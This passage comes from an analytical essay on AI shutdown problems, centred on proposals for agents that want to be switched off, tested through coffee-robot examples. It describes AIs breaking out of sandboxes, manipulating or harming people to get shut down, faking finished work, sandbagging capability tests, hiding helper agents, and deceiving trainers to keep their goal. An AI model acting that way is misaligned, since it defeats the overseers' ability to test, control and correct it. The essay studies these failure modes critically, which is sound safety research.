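The last row changes one number, so that switching off unasked scores the same as waiting. In this game, this one-sided design works at least as well for the person as Nayebi's, because the robot can drop a plan that it thinks is bad. The robot still asks about the doubtful plan if the person errs only 20% of the time. But in Nayebi's version with many rounds, switching off is permanent, so a robot that expected a long run of bad plans would switch itself off. A designer could avoid this trade-off by giving the robot a separate option to drop the plan and stay on, which would need no penalty.

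His proof for a single round allows for error in what the agent has learned. With the weights above and errors of 0.01 in both the learned scores and planning, the proof guarantees only that the agent breaks a safety rule in at most about 12% of cases. Wider gaps between the weights would lower that figure if the errors stayed the same size.

The guarantee for many rounds covers very few agents. Let γ be the value the agent gives to a point in the next round compared with a point now. The proof requires every safety margin to be larger than 2 × *M* × γ / (1 − γ), where *M* is the sum of the four safety weights plus the most the task can add. The margin that protects caution is smaller than the weight on caution, and *M* is more than four times that weight because the other three safety weights are larger. The condition can hold only if γ / (1 − γ) is below 1/8, which means γ is below 1/9.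 Such an agent would hardly plan ahead. A more patient agent with the same ranking might behave well, but this proof doesn't cover it.

The ranking also doesn't require the robot to mention its worn valve. The robot's truthfulness score is +1 if everything it says is true, so it gets the full score by saying nothing. Nayebi also describes a measure meant to penalise any change the agent makes to the probability of a press, up or down. Taken literally, that would penalise a truthful fault report. His formula is narrower and covers only whether somebody could still switch the robot off, which a report doesn't affect.

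A designer who wanted fault reports could add a score for them, ranked below truthfulness and caution but above the task. The robot would then take time to report a worn valve, but it wouldn't lie about a sound one. It also wouldn't break a sound valve, as long as the measure of caution counts broken valves.

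## Can an agent safely be built to want shutdown?

A robot that reports faults works normally until it finds a reason to stop. A more radical design gives the agent a constant preference for shutdown and relies on its surroundings to keep it working. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) showed in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this preference may be easy to produce. For the kind of agent they studied, a designer only has to shift the reward scale.

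### The reward for being off

Martin and colleagues studied AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every environment a computer could simulate and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but theorists use it to reason about very capable agents. The probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and observes nothing more.

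They prove that an agent of this kind behaves exactly as if death led to a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. Nobody has to write this 0 into the agent, because steps that never happen add nothing to its total reward.

Suppose the coffee robot is such an agent and has ten steps of work ahead, each with a reward of 0.2. Working is worth 2 and being off is worth 0, so it stays on. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, each step is worth −0.8 and the ten steps total −8. Being off is still worth 0, so the robot switches itself off.

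Subtracting the same amount from every reward usually changes nothing, because all the options fall together. Here one option stays where it was. If the designers wrote in a reward for being off and lowered that too, the robot would go back to work:

| Reward for each step of work | Reward for each step of being off | Ten steps of work | Ten steps of being off | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
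| 0.2 | 0 | **2** | 0 | Works |
| −0.8 | 0 | −8 | **0** | Switches itself off |
| −0.8 | −1 | **−8** | −10 | Works |

Martin and colleagues prove the general version for an agent that knows its environment exactly. If rewards are never negative and some other action is worth more than 0, the agent avoids any action certain to kill it immediately. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

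Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar problem. According to *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023), the standard practice of assigning zero value to everything after a run ends can bias an agent in ways its designers didn't intend. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns that an agent with negative rewards may do best by ending the run as early as possible. Engineers often prevent this by giving the agent an "alive bonus" for every step it survives.

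*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports the effect in trained agents. With positive rewards, the agents always continued until time ran out and never learned the task. With negative rewards, they did well when completing the task was the only way to end a run. In a task with several endings, their runs were shorter but they succeeded less often. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tiny tests for the same bias, one that scores every step +1 and another that scores every step −1.

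So the sign of the reward can make a real agent prefer an early end. These agents had no concept of shutdown and had learned only which moves ended a simulated run. Their failures are still a warning to anyone who wants to use negative rewards deliberately, because an agent that wants a run to end may end it in the quickest way instead of the intended one.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reward scale could serve as a tripwire, a device that stops a system when it crosses some limit. Somebody usually has to specify the limit, and a clever system may find a way around it. An agent that wants to be off would instead stop itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it could make itself far more intelligent. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end itself is a significant design challenge.

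They also show that each danger AIXI survives makes it more confident that it was never in danger, because no agent can learn from its own death. In the long run, it becomes certain that what it is doing won't kill it, whatever the true risk, though it may still believe that some action it has never tried would be fatal. If this carries over to agents that want to be off, they would give up on ways of shutting down that had failed but keep hoping that untried ones would work.

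### Work in exchange for shutdown

An agent that shuts itself down immediately is useless. Goldstein and Robinson therefore propose giving an agent shutdown as its only final goal and placing it in an "unfriendly environment" that keeps it from shutting down. People remove the obstacles in return for work. The agent can also overcome the obstacles by itself, but ideally only with an ability that would be dangerous anyway.

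In the paper's example, an AI could reach the shutdown button by hacking open a safe, but people would also let it reach the button once it had done enough tasks. If developers worry about an AI getting onto the internet, they can put the shutdown instructions on a website, where an AI that gets online will find and use them. For a robot, the paper suggests a locked room with a shutdown button outside the door. If developers worry about disobedience, they can order the AI not to shut itself down, so that it must disobey to reach its goal without permission.

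Goldstein and Robinson call giving an AI the goal of being shut down "beneficial goal misalignment". Shutdown is easy to state and achieve, unlike the human goals that most designers try to give an AI. But it is of no use to people in itself, so the AI has to do useful work in exchange for being shut down.

Zhang (2023) made a similar proposal in *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, named after a cartoon character who exists only to finish a task and then vanish. Because designers struggle to build an AI that neither resists shutdown nor provokes it, Zhang proposed to "steer straight into Scylla" by choosing the second failure. He acknowledged that nobody may yet know how to give an AI such a goal in a stable form. In the discussion beneath the proposal, he argued that the goal is much simpler than full corrigibility, since designers who attempt the shutdown problem already produce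 it by accident. That is some evidence that a lean toward shutdown is easy to produce, but weaker evidence that designers can build an agent that wants only its own program to stop and keeps wanting that as it becomes more capable.

In Goldstein and Robinson's simple training method, developers put a shutdown button in the training environment and give the agent a large reward whenever it presses the button. They could count the agent as shut down when its use of computing power falls below a set threshold. The goal of shutting down would suit an agent built for any job, whereas a safe goal for making paperclips wouldn't help with an agent that writes software.

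They think this is much easier than training an agent to have utility indifference, which needs an exact balance between two goals. An agent whose only final goal is shutdown has nothing to balance against it, so an imprecise reward does less harm.

The method still doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the intended goal. Goldstein and Robinson describe a simulated robot that its programmers tried to teach to pick up a ball, but it learned to hold its hand in front of the ball so that the people judging it thought it had succeeded. The bargain over work has the same weakness. If the café staff switch the robot off once they believe it has made enough good coffee, it has a reason to make them believe this even if it's false. For example, it could reheat and serve yesterday's coffee if nobody would complain before closing time.

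### A tripwire that the agent wants to set off

Goldstein and Robinson think the tripwire is perhaps the design's biggest advantage. Developers who release an ordinary AI have to keep checking whether it has gained a dangerous ability. A shutdown-seeking AI that gained one would reveal it by shutting down.

Conitzer compares this design with other tripwires, which monitor an AI for dangerous thoughts or actions. Their designers may not know what to look for, and the AI may be trying to hide the signs. An AI that wants to be off has no reason to hide an ability that would let it shut itself down. The design also requires less of people than an ordinary off switch, which depends on them judging correctly that the AI is dangerous and then being willing to give up its benefits.

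One objection is that the design gives an AI a special reason to acquire dangerous abilities, because it needs them to reach its shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that such abilities would help with most other goals too, so other AIs would want them about as much, and that a shutdown-seeking AI would use them only to shut down. The first reply seems reasonable. The second holds only if using the abilities to shut itself down directly is easier than using them to provoke people into doing it. For example, a robot that has learned to pick locks will open the door in front of its button, unless letting the customers' dog out of the yard would get it switched off sooner.

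The agent's options therefore have to be ordered by difficulty. Goldstein and Robinson want doing the work to be the agent's easiest route to shutdown, and escaping without doing it to require a large leap in ability. But escaping must also be easier than causing serious harm. Conitzer makes this point about AIs that understand people well enough to manipulate them. He suggests giving such an AI puzzles about what other people think and believe, and letting it exit as soon as it solves them. The puzzles have to be easier than manipulating the people it talks to.

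His own website example shows how hard this is to get right. He suggests a public web page that releases the AI if anybody visits it. An AI that could manipulate people could surely get somebody to visit, but so could a harmless chatbot, since people click on links all the time. A curious stranger might even visit unprompted. The chatbot would shut down on its first day, and the developers would learn nothing about whether it was dangerous.

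### Two sandboxes and a second goal

In Conitzer's version, the AI's first goal is to be off. Its second goal, which counts only if it fails at the first, is to do something useful. He also considers Goldstein and Robinson's version, in which the AI's only goal is to be shut down and people promise to switch it off if it does a reasonable job.

The two versions have different weaknesses. The promise works only if the AI believes it, and it gives the AI a reason to make unfinished work look finished. An AI with a second goal doesn't need to trust anybody, and it gains nothing from faking its work unless its designers have also described the job badly. But this version works only if the AI really gives up on the first goal for a while and treats the second as less important.

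The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes. The inner one is only strong enough that an escape would worry its designers. Just outside it is a very simple, fast and reliable shutdown button. The outer sandbox is as hard and slow to break out of as the designers can make it. The AI can still talk to people through a restricted channel, such as text messages, so that it can do its work. Its instructions say that the preferred way to shut down is to press the button between the sandboxes, not to break out of the outer one.

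The AI's channel to people is the weak point, because an AI that can't escape might still be able to persuade people to act for it. Conitzer responds that the designers have then made the inner sandbox too strong, and should add an exit that any AI with that kind of skill can open. Cutting the channel might not be safe either. He considers sealing an AI in completely, shutting it down after a while, and only then reading its answers to scientific questions. The AI might have written those answers to trick people into turning it back on outside the sandbox, in case they looked before shutting it down.

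Developers can combine all of this with other methods. They can make the second goal as safe as they know how and add the shutdown goal as a failsafe. Research on getting AIs to change their surroundings as little as possible would also help, because developers could use it to specify more precisely that the AI should press the button and do nothing else.

### What would have to be true for it to work?

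Conitzer tries to state the conditions under which the design would guarantee safety. He describes an AI by a list of scores, one for each capability. A list is dangerous if it would let the AI break out of the outer sandbox, manipulate people, create further AIs or do anything else that is dangerous. He assumes that for every dangerous list there is another list, lower on every score, such that:

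- **(a)** an AI with the lower scores, or any higher ones, can break out of the inner sandbox;
- **(b)** people will at some point test an AI with scores between the two lists, and finish testing it before they try anything more powerful;
- **(c)** that AI will immediately break out and press the button;
- **(d)** people will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

His informal theorem is that, if all this holds, people will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities. If they did, then by (a) and (b) they would already have tested a weaker AI that could escape from the inner sandbox. By (c), that AI would have escaped and shut itself down, and by (d), they would have stopped there, so they couldn't have built the dangerous one.

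Suppose that hacking becomes dangerous at a score of 8 and the inner sandbox opens at 5. Developers who test AIs with scores of 3 and 6 will see the second one shut down, and won't build the next, which would have scored 9. The argument fails if any one of the assumptions does:

| What happens | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| The next AI is poor at hacking but dangerously persuasive, and the sandbox has no exit for persuasion | (a) |
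| The developers go straight from an AI that scores 3 to one that scores 9 | (b) |
| The AI that scores 6 could get out, but puts it off to finish its work | (c) |
| The AI that scores 6 shuts down, and the developers strengthen the sandbox and build the one that scores 9 | (d) |

Conitzer says the exercise is meant to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof. I think (d) matters more than it seems to. If developers would stop after a single warning, an ordinary hacking test with a pass mark of 5 would protect them just as well, as long as the AI did its best. An AI that wants to be shut down has a reason to do its best, whereas one that wants to stay on may deliberately fail. So the design helps most if the main obstacle is AIs hiding what they can do, and least if it is companies ignoring their test results.

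The design could also help by luck. Suppose nobody has thought of persuasion as a danger, so the sandbox has no exit that persuasion would open. If the AI happens to become skilled at hacking first, it still gets out and shuts down, which gives people a reason to be more careful before a dangerously persuasive AI arrives.

Assumption (c) depends on the AI's motives. Conitzer considers the possibility that a capable AI would start to care about things nobody told it to, such as its own survival or learning about the world. Training might also produce an AI that seems to pursue the goal when people test it but stops in other situations. Goldstein and Robinson admit that their design does little to prevent a dangerous AI from imitating a safe one until its release, or to prevent an AI that can change its own goals from losing the shutdown goal.

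### Replies to the manipulation objection

Soares and colleagues rejected the idea of building agents that want to be shut down, because such agents might manipulate or harm people to get their shutdown buttons pressed. Goldstein and Robinson divide this objection into two worries, that manipulation might make the agents dangerous and that people might shut them down so often that they would be useless. They answer that either problem would be a flaw in the agent's environment, which designers can fix.

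One correction is to shut the agent down slowly if it misbehaves. People cut its computing power until it is almost off, leaving it too little to keep manipulating anyone or to speed up the process. Misbehaving then becomes a worse way to reach its goal of being shut down than doing its work.

Whether this deters the agent depends on how much it minds waiting. The coffee robot values being off at 10 and expects a 0.6 chance of being shut down if it works and a 0.95 chance if it splashes boiling water on customers, so working is worth 6 to it and splashing 9.5. Now suppose that splashing leads to a month of being almost off before the final shutdown. If the delay halves the value of being off, splashing is worth 4.75 and the robot works. If the robot is patient and the delay reduces that value by only a twentieth, splashing is still worth about 9, so the robot splashes.

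Keeping the promise to the robot would do more. If the staff reliably switch it off at closing time after a good day, working is worth nearly 10, which is more than splashing is worth even without any delay. This is easy for a café, which closes at night, but would be much harder for a city that had to switch off its water pumps every evening. The approach also requires the robot to count each night's shutdown as a success, even though somebody will turn it on again in the morning.

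Goldstein and Robinson's second reply is that developers can learn from failures that do little harm. After an AI draws disturbing animals to get itself switched off, the developers change its environment so that this no longer works, and start again with a new version. They add that shutdown-seeking AIs that have passed their checks could help design the environments for new ones.

Correcting failures works best when they are early and mild. Each correction closes off a method that the developers have seen, so the next version has to use one they haven't, which may not be as harmless as an unpleasant picture. Goldstein and Robinson say that a decisive objection would have to show that nobody can design suitable surroundings, and they doubt that this would be easy to show. They may be right, but a developer choosing between designs has to ask which one is likely to work, and an approach can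 be possible but unlikely to succeed.

Their third reply is to use shutdown-seeking AIs only during development. Developers would build these AIs first, because they are unlikely to harm anyone, and use them to test whether the development methods are safe. They would then use the same methods to build and release AIs with other goals, such as making paperclips. The released AIs would have no reason to manipulate their users into turning them off, and companies would lose little by adopting the approach.

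Goldstein and Robinson concede that the released AIs would no longer have the tripwire. Their case for the shutdown goal raises another difficulty. They recommend it partly because it is easier to teach than other goals, so developers who succeed in teaching it can't be confident that the same methods will teach a harder one. They might not discover that the methods had failed until they had built an AI that wants to stay on.

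### Pressing the button without being off

An agent rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may learn to care about pressing the button rather than about shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson point out that it would then have an incentive to disable the button so that it could press it without shutting down. Conitzer adds that the agent might press the button many times or gather resources to make sure that it had pressed it. But if the agent's goal is to be off, it may find other ways to shut itself down, including disastrous ones.

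Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the goal in more deeply, with the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues describe. Conitzer suggests a goal that joins the two parts, which is to press the button and thereby shut down. Suppose the coffee robot has 100 steps left and can press its working button now, disable the button and press it at every step, or pull out its own battery:

| How the designers reward the robot | Presses the working button | Disables the button and keeps pressing | Pulls out its battery |
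|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for each press | 10 | **1,000** | 0 |
| −1 for each step it stays on | **0** | −100 | **0** |
| −1 for each step, and −200 for ending in any other way | **0** | −100 | −200 |

Rewarding each press leads to the failure that Goldstein and Robinson fear. Negative rewards stop the robot from playing with a broken button, but leave it indifferent between the button and the battery. The extra penalty expresses Conitzer's joint goal numerically and makes the robot press the button. But the designers have to recognise the other endings during training, and they can't be sure what the robot has learned about an ending they didn't think of.

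Engineers also have to avoid rewarding progress towards shutdown. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* warns that an agent rewarded for steps towards shutdown might stay on to collect more reward, and it describes a similar case in a computer game. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ends the game. The learned reward included points for getting close to the key, so the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Goldstein and Robinson's method avoids this problem if the agent gets no reward until it shuts down. But engineers often add rewards for progress, because a system learns slowly when it is rewarded only at the end.

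### Starting it again with a higher wall

Suppose an AI gets out of its sandbox and shuts down before doing any useful work. Goldstein and Robinson would say that its designers should improve its surroundings, but Conitzer's objection to simply making the exit harder to reach applies here. Each is right in some cases. A harmless chatbot that got somebody to click on a link needs stronger barriers, while an AI that has learned to hack needs closer investigation. The developers have to decide which kind they have, and wanting their AI back may bias them toward the easier fix.

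Each time the developers make it harder to get out, they shrink the margin between the hacking skill an AI needs to get out and the skill that makes it dangerous. Suppose they think hacking becomes dangerous at some score from 6 to 10, with every score in that range equally likely. If an AI needs a score of 5 to get out, it can always do so before it is dangerous. If they raise the requirement to 7, there is a 25% chance that it becomes dangerous first. At 8, the chance is 50%, although nothing has gone wrong so far and the developers probably feel safer than when they started.

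Conitzer fears an arms race between developers willing to take ever bigger risks. He thinks things would probably go wrong eventually even if they studied every shutdown and fixed its particular cause, because an AI could develop a dangerous ability that nobody had foreseen. He notes that this applies to any approach that relies on shutting an AI down after a warning. The shutdown goal may still give a clearer warning than most, since the AI has demonstrated the ability rather than just scored well on a test.

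A related problem is the work lost while an AI looks for a way out. Conitzer expects companies to limit this, because they will want their AIs to make good decisions anyway, for example when spending customers' money. He also suggests exits that an AI finds either right away or never. These would reduce the lost work, but they would not detect abilities that take time to use. Suppose the exit is a puzzle that an AI will solve in ten minutes or not at all. An AI that needs three days to break into a computer system will fail the puzzle and start working, but it may still be able to break out of the outer sandbox given three days. Designers can give it longer to try, but then they lose more work and risk a shutdown at a bad moment.

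### Anyone can offer it the switch

Goldstein and Robinson suggest giving each user a personal shutdown command, so that every user has control over the AI. But anyone who could shut the AI down could also get it to work for them by promising shutdown in return. A thief in the café could offer to shut the robot down if it opens the till. An agent with any goal can be bribed, but most bribes require the briber to give something up, and the thief would give up nothing. The staff could train the robot to accept only their offers, which would give it a second goal alongside shutdown.

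Forged stop orders are a similar problem. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, models that could not check who had sent a stop order tended either to ignore genuine orders or to obey forged ones. The models that most reliably obeyed genuine orders were also the easiest to stop with a forged order hidden in a file. xAI's Grok 4.6, for example, stopped in 15 of 32 runs with a forged order, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B stopped in none. A signature check made models much less likely to ignore genuine orders. On one set of tasks, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of tests without the check and in none with it.

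An ordinary agent has a reason to check the signature on a shutdown order, because stopping for a forged one means losing its work. An agent that wants to be off has no such reason, since a forged order that switches it off is as good as a real one. The designers would have to build the check into the button itself, so that a forged order fails even if the agent would like to believe it is real.

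### Helpers left behind, and a goal it won't give up

An agent that gets switched off in return for work may build other agents to do the work faster. Goldstein and Robinson consider an agent that must produce enough paperclips and creates specialised helpers that don't want to be shut down. They reply that an AI building a helper faces the same risks as people building an AI, because the helper could learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one badly. A shutdown-seeking AI would therefore want safe helpers, and since a shutdown goal is a general way to make an agent safe, it might well give them that goal too.

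But the AI faces these risks only until it is switched off. Suppose the coffee robot builds a helper with a 0.1% chance per hour of going badly wrong, and expects to be switched off ten hours later. The robot faces about a 1% risk that the helper will spoil its plans. If the helper keeps running for 300 hours, the staff face a risk of about 26%. By its own standards, the robot might reasonably skip the safety work to save an hour. The staff could refuse to switch the robot off until all its helpers were off, which would give the robot a reason either to stop them or to hide them.

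Goldstein and Robinson also admit that their agents may resist losing the shutdown goal. Suppose the robot expects a 90% chance of being off tonight if it keeps its present goal, and a 20% chance if the staff replace that goal with an ordinary one. If being off is worth 10 to it now, the change would lower its expected value, judged by its present goal, from 9 to 2.

In the simplest case, the staff can switch the robot off first and change its goal while it is off. The robot gets what it wants, so it has no reason to object. This doesn't work if the robot wants to stay off for good, because it would foresee being turned back on with a new goal. It also doesn't work with further training, the usual way to change an AI's goals, because the system has to run while it is being trained. An agent that understood the process could give whatever answers made its trainers think they had succeeded.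 The third reply to the manipulation objection avoids this problem if developers train each new AI from scratch, but not if they retrain one that already wants to be off.

### Has anyone trained one?

A non-exhaustive search found nobody who had deliberately trained an agent to seek shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson report no data, and Conitzer's paper has no experiment. The imitation-learning agents with negative rewards come closest, but their preference for ending a run was a side effect that researchers were trying to remove.

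*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes related work on a small language model that chooses between two answers, KEEP and STOP, in invented shutdown scenarios. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to shift it towards STOP while trying to leave its answers to other questions unchanged. They point out that a KEEP answer doesn't show that the model wants to survive. By the same reasoning, a STOP answer wouldn't show that it wants to be shut down. Accepting a shutdown that somebody else has proposed also falls far short of working to bring one about.

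In a first experiment, researchers could train simple agents on a grid with a shutdown button behind a locked door. The agents could earn the key by collecting coins or find a longer way around the door, and a simulated overseer would press the button if they broke something. The researchers would then test the agents on new grids: one with the door open, one with no way around it, one with a button that could be disabled, and one with too few coins to earn the key. The last grid matters most, because an agent that can't earn its shutdown has a strong reason to break things so that the overseer presses the button.
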